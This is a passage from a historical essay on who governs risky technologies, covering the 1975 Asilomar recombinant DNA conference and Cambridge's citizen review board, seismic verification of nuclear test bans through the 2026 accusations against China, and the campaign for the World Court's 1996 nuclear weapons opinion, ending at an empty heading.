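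### Asilomar

The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues write in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that they limited attendance to get a frank discussion of the risks. They invited people who used the technique or were considering it, people the session chairmen chose, and experts on the hazards. They did not ask government agencies to send official representatives. Of the 155 participants, 83 came from American institutions, 51 from foreign ones and 21 from the press. The organizers taped the sessions but proposed that the Academy forbid anyone to copy or distribute the tapes.

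According to Cobb, nobody from China or the developing world attended the Asilomar conference. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that grew out of the antiwar movement, had no representative there either. Its Boston-area chapter sent an open letter instead, which Scheffler (2025) quotes in *Asilomar Goes Underground*: "Decisions at this crossroad of biological research cannot be made without public participation."

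The organizers drafted a statement on the third day, and the participants argued over it section by section and voted by show of hands. Some, including James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, saw no danger and wanted no restrictions. Nearly everyone else agreed that scientists should build containment into the design of each experiment and match it to the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment.

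| Level of risk | Which experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists can assess accurately and expect to be tiny | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, cotton-plugged pipettes |
| Low | New kinds of organism that should be little more harmful than the originals | No pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | A real chance of an organism that could cause significant disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, negative air pressure, weakened hosts and vectors |
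| High | Possible severe disease or ecological disruption | Airlocks, showers on leaving, filtered or incinerated exhaust air, rigorously tested hosts and vectors |

The conference's most original idea was to use weakened hosts, bacteria bred so that they could not survive outside the laboratory, which would make an escape matter much less. The participants also agreed to keep deferring some experiments, such as cloning toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, and growing more than ten liters of a culture that could make something harmful.

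Berg and his colleagues acknowledged how little they knew. They wrote that "this ignorance" had compelled them to be cautious, that the levels were provisional, and that many of the hazards might prove smaller than they suspected. They also admitted that molecular biologists did not generally study how bacteria survive in the wild and would need help from people who did. The scientists who could make the new organisms therefore knew less than doctors and microbial ecologists about how such organisms might spread.

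### What stayed off the agenda

The organizers kept biological weapons out of the discussion. According to the South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), they knew that many participants were worried about these weapons, but they feared an alarmist reaction. Their stated reason was that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already covered the subject. The Soviet Union had signed the convention but had recently begun a secret weapons program. Cobb writes that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it.

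Participants hardly discussed commercial use, although a few companies had sent researchers. Some weeks earlier, Berg had been horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly moved to patent a key technique. Cobb thinks that if this had become public, self-regulation would have looked like a way to get rich quick.

The omission of ethics is less clear-cut, because the program included a session on ethical and legal concerns. But GMWatch, a group critical of genetic engineering, quotes the historian Charles Weiner, who concluded that the meeting dealt with "the means, not the ends" and excluded human genetic intervention and possible abuses of the research.

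The participants also never discussed the draft's section on checking that laboratories followed the rules. The organizers dropped it from the published statement, noting that it mainly concerned American institutions, and attached an outline of a monitoring scheme to their report.

The narrow agenda has a decent defense. Twenty-five years after Asilomar, one of the four non-scientists invited there, whose role had been to explain the penalties society might impose after an accident, brought many of the leaders back with historians, ethicists and officials. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), they agreed that the first meeting had succeeded only because the organizers deliberately narrowed the questions. Scientists could settle in four days how to handle a bacterium, but could not have settled whether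 anyone should alter human genes.

### The federal guidelines

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, turned the Asilomar statement into guidelines. Its drafting committee consisted mainly of biomedical researchers. The NIH released the final version on 23 June 1976. It ranked laboratories from P1, the least secure, to P4, and used a separate scale for weakened bacteria and vectors, on which EK2 was a fairly strict grade.

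The NIH guidelines were binding only on researchers the agency funded. They were voluntary for private companies, as AI companies' first safety commitments would be. In 1977 Senator Edward Kennedy asked Donald Fredrickson, the NIH's director, whether industry was following them. Fredrickson thought companies' precautions were very probably just as strict, but when Kennedy pressed him, he replied, "I don't know that."

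### Cambridge objects

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in the crowded city of Cambridge, Massachusetts. In February 1976 it advertised a public meeting about the project in the classified section of a local newspaper. Scheffler notes that the advertisement described renovating space for research on cells, tumors and viruses but did not mention recombinant DNA. Few people came. Several Harvard biologists thought the laboratory unsafe, and in June a Boston weekly ran a cover story on the dispute. A secretary showed the article to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had been fighting the university for years.

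The first city council hearing took place on the day the NIH released its guidelines. Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist who had helped organize Asilomar, brought a copy. The Science History Institute's podcast *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025), which draws on recordings of the hearings, includes an exchange between Councilor David Clem and Mark Ptashne, a Harvard researcher whose own work was at stake. Ptashne assured the council that no recombinant experiment had ever produced a known dangerous organism, and Clem asked him what the hell he was going to do if one did.

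Vellucci wanted a guarantee of zero risk, which no scientist could give. Clem decided that he was not competent to judge the scientific risk, so he more usefully looked at how the scientists had arrived at their rules. He told Singer that people with an interest in an activity should not regulate it. Jonathan King, an MIT molecular biologist who opposed the laboratory, compared the guidelines to "having the tobacco industry write guidelines for tobacco safety". King thought scientists should settle technical questions, such as which pipette to use, but that whether to go ahead at all was a political question for the people who paid the taxes and bore the risk.

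After a second hearing in July, the council rejected the mayor's proposal to ban all recombinant work for two years. It voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. Some later histories describe a halt to all recombinant research, but the narrower version fits what Time's *Doomsday* reported, that Harvard and MIT agreed to pause their P3 work.

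### The citizens' board

The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. Sullivan (1976) explained in a letter to the council that a board mixing supporters, opponents and neutrals would split into camps competing for the neutrals. He also ruled out a board of biologists, because the dispute had begun among them and nearly all of them had a fixed view. He therefore chose residents who had no stake in the research.

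Sullivan named nine people:

- the city's health commissioner, as chairman
- a doctor board-certified in infectious diseases
- a public health nurse who was also a social worker
- a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board of directors
- a structural engineer
- a businessman who had been mayor
- a former city councilor who had chaired its health committee
- a member of a neighborhood citizens' committee
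- Sheldon Krimsky, who taught urban and environmental policy at Tufts University

Later accounts give the board seven or eight members, perhaps because some left. It was somewhat more expert and less neutral than its reputation suggests. Scheffler describes Krimsky as aligned with Science for the People. None of the members did biological research, but the doctor, the nurse and the commissioner knew about infection, the subject on which the Asilomar scientists had admitted they needed help.

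The board had to decide whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. It could hire consultants, see laboratory plans, and request reports from the universities' own biohazard committees. Its members met twice a week for about four months. They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. They ran the inquiry like a trial, cross-examining experts on each side. Scheffler reports that they wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt", a demanding standard but one that scientists could conceivably meet, unlike the mayor's.

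Board members could weigh the dispute without working out the molecular biology themselves, by asking each expert what the other side had got wrong and seeing who had an answer. According to Cambridge Day, supporters of the research had the more polished argument, and the existing data favored them. The method has a weakness here, since polish may sway a jury. But the experts on the losing side thought the process fair. George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported it, both told The Harvard Crimson that the board had impressed them.

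The board unanimously recommended letting the research proceed, with safeguards somewhat stricter than the NIH's. The members wrote that such decisions should not be left to "the inner circles of the scientific establishment". They argued that their varied membership had protected them from the "empathy factor", their term for worry that the universities would lose funds or good researchers under a ban. They also declared the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering beyond their remit. The citizens thus narrowed the question much as the scientists at Asilomar had, though the city manager had already narrowed it for them.

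### The ordinance

The council passed the board's proposals into law on 7 February 1977 by nine votes to none. Vellucci first tried to ban the research outright. When that failed, he voted for the ordinance but filed an affidavit recording his opposition, Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*.

Cambridge took most of its technical rules from the federal government. The city's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required "strict conformity" with the NIH guidelines and their later amendments, but it applied them to everyone in the city, including private companies. It also created a way to check compliance, which the Asilomar conference had not discussed. A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review every proposed experiment, visit laboratories, and set up a procedure for staff to report violations. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day,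 and the health commissioner could close their laboratories.

Several other additions protected laboratory workers, whom nobody at Asilomar had represented. Institutions had to train all laboratory staff in safety, investigate unusual illnesses and report them to the city, and try to detect whether engineered bacteria were surviving in workers' intestines. Each institution's biohazard committee had to include technicians and a community member with no ties to the institution, approved by the city's health board.

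The city's rules for the experiments themselves were only a little stricter than the NIH's. P3 work had to use bacteria and vectors of at least EK2 grade, and Cambridge banned anything the NIH considered more hazardous than that combination. If the NIH later relaxed the containment for an experiment, the city's committee had to review the change before it could apply in Cambridge.

Some scientists found the city's restrictions burdensome. David Baltimore, an MIT virologist and Nobel laureate who had helped organize Asilomar, complained to the university's provost that the city forbade work that was "legal by NIH" standards. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote. Some Harvard researchers borrowed laboratory space elsewhere. The city's new health commissioner was unmoved and suggested that if suitably safe organisms did not exist, scientists had a reason to create them.

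### How dangerous it was

The hazard turned out to be much smaller than people had feared. Scientists developed a crippled strain of *E. coli* that detergent, sunlight or human bile could kill. Researchers also tried some of the experiments thought to be risky in a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick, a former center of the US biological weapons program, with reassuring results. Specialists in infectious disease largely agreed that the ordinary laboratory strain could not colonize a normal human gut. In December 1977 the NIH met to consider relaxing its guidelines, and *Recombinant DNA* (Carlson and Goldhaber, 1977) reported an overflow crowd. The NIH later loosened the guidelines so far that Harvard no longer needed its P3 laboratory for recombinant work and turned the space into offices.

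So the scientists had been right to say that the danger might prove smaller than they suspected. This does not show that caution was a mistake, since some of the experiments that settled the question had not been done in 1975. The citizens' board, which had rejected the mayor's ban, also proved right that the work could go on safely. The ordinance's strictest limits look excessive in hindsight, but so do the NIH's. One success does not show that lay panels are generally reliable, particularly since this one had time, money for consultants, access to the laboratories, and scientists willing to argue with each other in front of it.

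### Restraint or self-protection

Admirers of Asilomar see it as a rare case of people with a dangerous technology holding back before anyone forced them to. Molecular biology was intensely competitive, so the scientists gave something up by pausing, and Fredrickson thought that by restricting themselves they put at risk the freedom their work depended on. They also publicized the danger. Without that publicity, the Cambridge council would have had little to object to.

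The historian Susan Wright sees the Asilomar meeting as a political event. In an email quoted in Biosafety Now's *Spineless again*, she argues that it was meant to support an earlier decision that the NIH would develop voluntary controls, so the organizers had to exclude the most fundamental questions about military, industrial and medical uses. Cobb, who is more sympathetic, also believes that most participants accepted rules because they feared the federal government would impose harsher ones.

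These two accounts are compatible, because people may sincerely want to prevent an accident and also want to stay in charge of preventing it. The events of 1977 fit the second motive better. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the research, and scientists who had organized Asilomar were among those who testified and lobbied against strict controls. Kennedy withdrew support from his own bill in September, and none of the bills passed. By then the scientists had new evidence that the risk was small, so they were not only trying to stay in charge. But that evidence concerned laboratory accidents and had no bearing on weapons or on whether companies should have to follow any rules.

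### Whether the Cambridge rules held

Cambridge nearly lost its rules through neglect. In 1978 the council accidentally repealed the ordinance while passing another one, and by 1979 the biohazards committee had lost too many members to function. The repeal came to light in 1980, when Biogen, a new biotechnology company, wrote to the city about opening a laboratory there.

One of Biogen's investors at first recommended that the company go elsewhere. But neighboring cities had no settled rules and their residents were nervous, while in Cambridge, according to an internal company document, "the battle has been fought". Biogen worked closely with the city to revise the ordinance, which passed in 1981 by eight votes to one, with Vellucci against. The company accepted monitoring, inspections and the cost of compliance, and in return avoided an annual permit review that could have shut down an expensive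 plant.

Biogen's role in writing the rules for its own factory does not look much like regulatory capture, though Stigler would have predicted that a company would take such a role. The rules were stricter than any the company faced from Washington, and former members of the board took part in the negotiations. By then the city had also lost much of its industry and wanted the jobs and taxes. Vellucci eventually cut the ribbon at Biogen's new plant and joked about the tax payments. By 2024, ninety communities around Boston had passed recombinant DNA rules.

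Other governments have since used lay panels to examine technical questions. In 1994 sixteen members of the public questioned experts on plant biotechnology at Britain's first "consensus conference", a format borrowed from Denmark. According to Times Higher Education's *Lay panel to witnesses academic witnesses* (1994), the organizers could only hope that the panel's report would influence policymakers. The Cambridge board, by contrast, advised a city council that had the power to close a laboratory.

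### Who decides now

In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for the conference's fiftieth anniversary. The organizers invited many of the groups missing in 1975, including social scientists, activists, Indigenous people and participants from China and the global South. They also put biological weapons on the agenda. With so many subjects and interests, the participants could not agree on one statement, so they published 27 "entreaties", each of which needed the support of only a tenth of them.

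Even at this much broader meeting, Cobb reports, hardly anyone took up gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a virus or bacterium in ways that may make it more dangerous, to learn what it could become. The organizers had suggested the subject, which has caused some of the bitterest disputes in biology.

In May 2025 President Trump issued an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until officials had written a new policy. The order moved the decision from researchers to the government, but it still worked mainly by withholding federal money. For laboratories that take none, it only told officials to draw up a strategy.

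## The nuclear test ban and the seismologists of non-nuclear states

The Cambridge board could judge a technical dispute partly because the scientists on each side had much the same data and argued in front of its members. For decades, the dispute over banning nuclear tests depended largely on whether a country could explode a bomb underground without anyone else noticing, but the governments setting off the bombs had the best data on that question. Fallout reveals a test in the air. If a country buries the bomb deep enough, the rock holds in the radioactivity and only vibrations get out.

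### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Earthquakes and explosions send out the same kinds of waves in different proportions. P waves squeeze and stretch the rock, as sound does air, and arrive first. S waves shake the rock sideways and arrive later. Both pass through the deep Earth, while surface waves spread around the outside.

Seismologists compare the arrival times of seismic waves at several stations to work out where an event happened and how deep it was, which rules out a nuclear test in most cases. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) cites a survey in which 90 percent of events of magnitude 4.5 or more had to be earthquakes, because they were over 30 kilometers deep or over 25 kilometers out to sea.

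The best test for the remaining events compares two magnitudes, one measured from the P wave and one from the surface waves. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, while an earthquake, in which two blocks of rock slip past each other, makes much stronger surface waves. In Nevada, earthquakes produced surface waves more than six times larger, on average, than explosions with the same P-wave magnitude. The test cannot distinguish a nuclear explosion from a large chemical one, which requires detecting radioactive gas or inspecting the site.

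To estimate an explosion's yield, seismologists use a formula fitted to past explosions of known size. Yield is the energy released, in kilotons, or thousands of tons of TNT. For the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, the formula published in 1992 is

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

where m is the P-wave magnitude, Y the yield in kilotons and log the logarithm to base 10. For a magnitude of 4.75, subtract 4.45 to get 0.30, and divide by 0.75 to get 0.40. The yield is 10 to the power 0.40, or about 2.5 kilotons. The answer depends heavily on the rock:

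| Formula | Basis | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|---|
| m = 3.9 + 0.67 log Y | Apparently used by US officials around 1959 | 19 kilotons |
| m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | Nevada, published 1981 | about 10 kilotons |
| m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | Kazakhstan, published 1992 | 2.5 kilotons |

Hot rock beneath Nevada weakens the waves, so the same bomb looks smaller there. Even with the right formula, American officials put the uncertainty of an estimate from P waves alone at a factor of two, which gives the Kazakh example a 95 percent confidence range of roughly 1.25 to 5 kilotons. Combining independent measurements narrows the range. If Z methods each have an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is K to the power 1/√Z, so three methods with a factor of two give about 1.5. But small explosions may produce no usable wave except the P wave.

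### What the possessors knew, 1957–1963

The US carried out the first fully contained underground test, a 1.7-kiloton shot named Rainier, in Nevada in September 1957. The Atomic Energy Commission announced that no station more than 250 miles away had detected it. After scientists who knew this was wrong protested, the commission raised the figure to about 2,300 miles, based on a recording in Alaska. Richards and Zavales point out that the Alaskan record shows many similar wiggles from the same day, so the second figure was not sound either.

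The Rainier test was still the only source of evidence on underground nuclear explosions when a Conference of Experts met in Geneva in July 1958 to decide whether a test ban could be policed. A single Western team from the US, Britain, France and Canada faced delegations from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. No neutral country took part, and Scoville, in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, called it in effect a conference between the Soviet Union and the West. The Soviet delegates thought 100 to 110 monitoring posts would be enough. Two young American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 stations worldwide to identify nine in ten events of one kiloton or more. The conference settled on a British plan for up to 170 posts, which would identify nine in ten events of five kilotons or more.

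In January 1959 the American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that, in light of new tests in Nevada, the agreed monitoring network would work only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. Only two of the eight underground shots had produced usable data. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, then told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s it was apparent that the correct number was about zero.

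Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, raised a different worry, that a country could muffle, or "decouple", a test by setting off the bomb in a huge underground cavity. He calculated that this might shrink the signal by a factor of up to 300. An American panel thought a tenfold reduction in apparent yield was more likely. Bethe, a physicist who presented the idea with Latter in Geneva, recalled that "the Russians seemed stunned by the theory of the big hole". They asked why a country serious about a treaty would spend money on ways to cheat on it.

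The nuclear states did not believe each other's measurements either. Soviet delegates refused to consider the Nevada data because the seismometers were not the model the experts had specified. In March 1960 Soviet engineers fired 660 tons of TNT in Kirgizia and reported a signal as strong as that from a five-kiloton shot in Nevada. "I personally do not accept the Russian statement," Latter said, because it came without supporting details. Richards and Zavales think the Soviet report was about right.

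Some of the American doubt was reasonable at the time. In December 1961 the US set off a three-kiloton device in New Mexico about 350 meters down, and seismologists placed it at 130 kilometers, a depth at which it would have passed for an earthquake. Much of the later progress came from monitoring tests that a full ban would have prevented. Still, Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could do what the US had wanted in 1963, and that the 170-post network, which nobody built, would have done about ten times better.

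States without nuclear weapons had little say in any of this. In 1962 the talks moved to a committee that included eight non-aligned states, which proposed that an international scientific commission, rather than the rival nuclear power, should decide which suspicious events to inspect. The Western governments rejected the proposal. The treaty of 1963 banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but it did not ban underground tests or set up any system of verification. Over the next three decades six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

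The dispute did benefit outsiders in one way. To settle its own doubts, the US government raised its spending on seismology from about $0.7 million a year to many times that, and paid for a standard network of about 125 stations, most of them abroad. Six of these and a station in Sweden recorded the first Soviet underground test in October 1961. A Swedish defense report published in 1962 apparently identified it as nuclear. Yet when the AEC announced another Soviet test in February 1962, the press mistook it for the first underground one.

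### Doubt as an argument against a ban

In 1974 the US and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. Nobody doubted that seismologists could detect explosions that large, so the dispute shifted to measuring their size. American analysts had known since the 1960s that a formula based on Nevada overestimates explosions elsewhere. The formula put an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965 at 300 kilotons. In 1977 the Air Force's reviewers accepted that estimates of Soviet tests needed a correction, but they adopted only about half of what the data suggested, to avoid underestimating any test. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

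According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), opponents of a full ban deliberately used the uncertainty in yield estimates. One Pentagon witness told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might, "with 95 percent probability", have been as large as 300. In fact, the chance that a 300-kiloton explosion would measure 150 or less was under one in 40. The Reagan administration insisted on CORRTEX, which times the shock wave using a cable buried beside the bomb. Monitors must know in advance where the bomb is, so the method is useless for detecting secret tests. Frank Gaffney, who had just left the Pentagon, wrote in 1988 that some officials valued it for that reason. They reasoned that the more time was spent on irrelevant techniques, "the easier it will be to stave off demands" for a complete ban.

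Van der Vink and Paine were themselves involved in the dispute. Van der Vink worked for a university consortium that was installing seismic stations in the Soviet Union, and Paine for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group running its own monitoring project. But the US Congress's technical advisers also found that the Soviet tests fell within the scatter expected if none had exceeded the limit. Van der Vink and Paine's explanation of why the charge lasted so long is also plausible: the agencies that judged whether a ban could be verified were the ones that wanted to go on testing.

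### Sweden's experts

Outsiders needed their own data to settle a dispute like this. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Seismic Methods for Monitoring Underground Explosions* (1969) brought together seismologists from ten countries, four of them nuclear powers. They judged that a world network could easily detect tests of ten kilotons or more, and most tests above one kiloton, but would have difficulty detecting smaller ones, especially if the tester muffled the explosion.

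Experts then met occasionally in Geneva. *The GSE Story* (Console 2025), by an Italian seismologist who took part, relates that after the July 1973 meeting two young researchers at Sweden's defense research institute, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided that such meetings would never achieve anything. They wanted a permanent group with a mandate from governments. On 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, with Ulf Ericsson of Sweden as chairman and Frode Ringdal of Norway as scientific secretary.

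The group's task was to design an international system for collecting, exchanging and analyzing seismic data. It had no say in whether to ban tests, which probably made it easier for the nuclear-armed states to agree to the group. Experts from Egypt, India, Japan, Nigeria and the United States came to the first session, and Soviet experts joined soon afterward. Chinese experts were taking part by 1986. A United Nations document on the group's work in the early 1990s lists Kenya, Peru and Zambia among the countries whose experts had presented national research.

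The group ran three global tests, mostly on ordinary earthquakes:

- In 1984 stations sent short summaries of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength, mainly over the telex links that weather services used.
- In 1991 they also exchanged the recorded waveforms, and data centers in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and the Washington area analyzed them.
- From January 1995 to February 2000 more than 50 countries ran stations, sent data or supplied staff for a prototype center in Arlington, Virginia, whose reviewed bulletins listed 99,212 events.

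The switch to waveforms did the most to narrow the expertise gap, because a country's own seismologists could check the recordings instead of relying on someone else's summary. The switch also depended on faster communications, since the telex lines of the 1970s carried only 80 bits a second.

### Three stations in Kazakhstan

Few outsiders had data from close to a Soviet test site, but in 1986 a private group got some. That January, Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the NRDC, had proposed that American and Soviet scientists set up stations around each other's test sites. Citizens would do "what their respective governments have been unable to accomplish", he wrote in a letter quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Joint Verification Experiments*. The proposal suited Moscow because the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had suspended testing the previous summer and wanted the US to join him. In May Evgeny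 Velikhov, vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, got government approval within a week.

Cochran (1987), in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, writes that the NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks. Seismologists from American universities opened the first station at Karkaralinsk on 9 July, and by the end of August there were three, each about 200 kilometers from the test site. Foundations, including MacArthur and Carnegie, paid most of the American costs, according to Berger, Brune and colleagues (1987), in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*. The early data were consistent with the Soviet Union having kept to the 150-kiloton limit.

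Both governments obstructed the project. The Reagan administration told Soviet seismologists that they could visit the planned stations in Nevada only if they first watched an American nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX. They refused, so they chose the sites in California from slides, rock samples and maps. After the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, an officer flew to each Kazakh station before every test and had the instruments sealed. For the first couple of months the stations were off about half the time. Cochran argued that this did little harm, because the project aimed to show that monitors could catch secret tests, and the shutdowns gave his group advance notice of the announced ones.

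Any country can monitor nuclear tests from thousands of kilometers away without permission, but the stations in Kazakhstan worked only as long as the Soviet government allowed it. Outsiders who test a company's AI models are in a position closer to that of the seismologists in Kazakhstan. The stations did set a precedent, and in 1988 a consortium of American universities and the US Geological Survey agreed with the Soviet Academy on a larger network of about 20 planned stations. Seismology did not end Soviet testing, though. In February 1989 two tests leaked radioactive gas, and the protests that followed in Kazakhstan helped to close the site in 1991.

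### The treaty and its network

Negotiations on a full test ban began in Geneva in January 1994. By then the Group of Scientific Experts had been designing and testing a monitoring system for 17 years, and the negotiators based the treaty's system on that work. Many of the group's members later worked for the new organization in Vienna or advised it as delegates. The prototype center in Virginia had handed over its software by early 2002.

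The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. Its monitoring system will have 337 facilities when complete, of which 307 are certified and operating, according to CTBTO (2026), a statement by the treaty's organization. The system consists of seismic stations, underwater microphones, detectors of very low-frequency sound in the air, and radionuclide stations and laboratories, which look for radioactive particles and gas. Every state that has signed the treaty is entitled to all the data, both raw and analyzed. Each member state, rather than the data center in Vienna, judges for itself whether an event was a nuclear test, so a government without seismologists still has to rely on someone else's.

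North Korea's six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017 were the network's real trial, and it detected all of them. The first, in October 2006, had a yield of less than a kiloton, and the network was little more than half built, but over 20 of its seismic stations recorded the explosion. Two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada detected traces of radioactive xenon, which pointed to a nuclear source. The largest test, in September 2017, measured about magnitude 6.

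### The missing ratifications

The negotiators had settled how to detect a test, but some governments still rejected the terms of the ban. The conference in Geneva worked by consensus, so India could block the text, and it did so in August 1996. India objected that the treaty set no deadline for the nuclear powers to disarm. It also objected to the rule for entry into force, which required ratification by 44 named states with nuclear reactors, including India. Britain, China and Russia had pressed for a rule that would cover India, Israel and Pakistan. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September by 158 votes to 3.

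As of February 2026, 187 states had signed the treaty and 178 had ratified it, but nine of the 44 required ratifications were missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the US have signed without ratifying. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it was matching the US position. Seven of the nine have nuclear weapons. The US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999, and opponents still argued that small tests could escape detection.

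The ban has held fairly well without legal force. NORSAR's *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, by the Norwegian institute that runs Norway's part of the network, counts only ten tests since 1996, and North Korea carried out all of those conducted this century. Detection probably deserves some of the credit, but the established nuclear powers also had the results of many earlier tests, and the US had computer simulations, so they gave up less by stopping than a newcomer would. The treaty allows inspectors to visit the site of a suspicious event, but only once it enters into force. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries rehearsed an inspection in Namibia in November 2026, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026).

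### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

In the autumn of 2025 President Trump said that the US would resume nuclear testing on an equal basis with other countries, and that Russia, China and others were testing in secret. He gave no dates or places that anyone could check against the records. On 6 February 2026 an American official, Thomas DiNanno, said that China had carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide it, as NDTV's *How A 2020 Tremor Through Central Asia Unmasked China's Nuclear Secrets* reported. China denied it and accused the US of looking for an excuse to test.

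Robert Floyd, the head of the organization in Vienna, replied the same day that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test on the day of the alleged explosion. On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event from China's Lop Nur test site, about 450 miles away. WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* quotes him as saying there was "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion".

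Floyd then confirmed that the network had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart. The coordinates he gave are nearly 60 kilometers apart, whereas Yeaw had described a single explosion. Floyd said the network can identify tests of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far below that. "With this data alone," he said, "it is not possible to assess the cause of these events with confidence." This did not contradict his first statement, but it was much more informative. Ben Dando, a seismologist at NORSAR, told NPR (2026) that the signal was weak, came from a single station, and could still have been natural.

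The formulas for Nevada and Kazakhstan imply that a magnitude 2.75 explosion has a yield of about 5 to 36 tons if nobody muffled it, and perhaps ten times that if somebody did. These figures are rough, because both formulas come from far larger tests in other rock. The ban covers explosions of any size, so NORSAR's claim that nobody can test without the network detecting it goes too far. Below a few hundred tons, a government with more instruments, or with spies and satellites, may know things that the treaty's members cannot check.

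The US has been working on the same blind spot. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment that used ordinary explosives in a tunnel to learn what a muffled test looks like. If the US publishes the recordings, seismologists elsewhere will be better able to judge its next accusation.

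## The World Court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons

On 8 July 1996, shortly before the UN General Assembly adopted the test ban that September, the International Court of Justice in The Hague (the World Court) gave the Assembly its opinion on whether any state may lawfully use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. Most of the governments that had asked for the opinion had no such weapons. The United States, Britain and France had urged the judges not to give an opinion.

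### Getting the question to the judges

A citizens' group cannot bring a case to the Court, and a state can sue another only if both have accepted the Court's authority over the dispute. The Court also gives advisory opinions, which bind nobody and need no defendant. Only certain UN bodies may request them. The General Assembly can ask about "any legal question", while an agency such as the World Health Organization (WHO) can ask only about matters within its own work.

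According to the Disarmament and Security Centre's *War or Health?*, by the early 1980s peace campaigners were suggesting that the World Court be asked for an advisory opinion, and groups in Japan, Germany, the US and elsewhere had tried their national courts. Harold Evans, a retired New Zealand magistrate, began campaigning for an opinion in 1986. In March 1987 he hand-delivered open letters to the prime ministers of New Zealand and Australia, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 Years Later* (2026), a history written from the campaign's side. In 1992 associations of doctors and lawyers joined the International Peace Bureau in launching the World Court Project, which more than 500 organizations eventually supported.

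The doctors concentrated on the WHO, whose governing assembly voted on 14 May 1993 to ask the Court whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful given their effects on health and the environment. The lawyers worked on the UN General Assembly, where Indonesia and Malaysia led the non-aligned states in gathering a majority, according to the Arms Control Association's *Looking Back*. On 15 December 1994 the General Assembly voted by 78 to 43, with 38 abstentions, to ask whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons "in any circumstance".

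The WHO's request for an opinion failed. *Written Statement of the Government of the United States of America* (1994) argued that the WHO was not competent to request one, and the International Court of Justice agreed by 11 votes to 3 in *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996). The judges relied on the "principle of speciality", which limits an international organization to the tasks its members gave it. They did not think the WHO's responsibility for health covered the legality of a weapon. Some states made a similar argument against the General Assembly, but the Assembly had dealt with nuclear disarmament since its first resolution, in 1946. If the campaign had relied only on its doctors, who knew most about what the weapons do to people, it would have got no opinion.

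Campaigners also collected millions of signed "declarations of public conscience". The phrase comes from the Martens clause, which first appeared in an 1899 treaty on the laws of war. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause keeps people under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Christopher Weeramantry, a Sri Lankan judge, wrote in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Weeramantry* that the Court had received nearly two million signatures and had no room for the rest. The largest number came from Japan. Weeramantry thought the signatures had some legal relevance. The majority cited the Martens clause but did not mention the signatures.

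### The hearings

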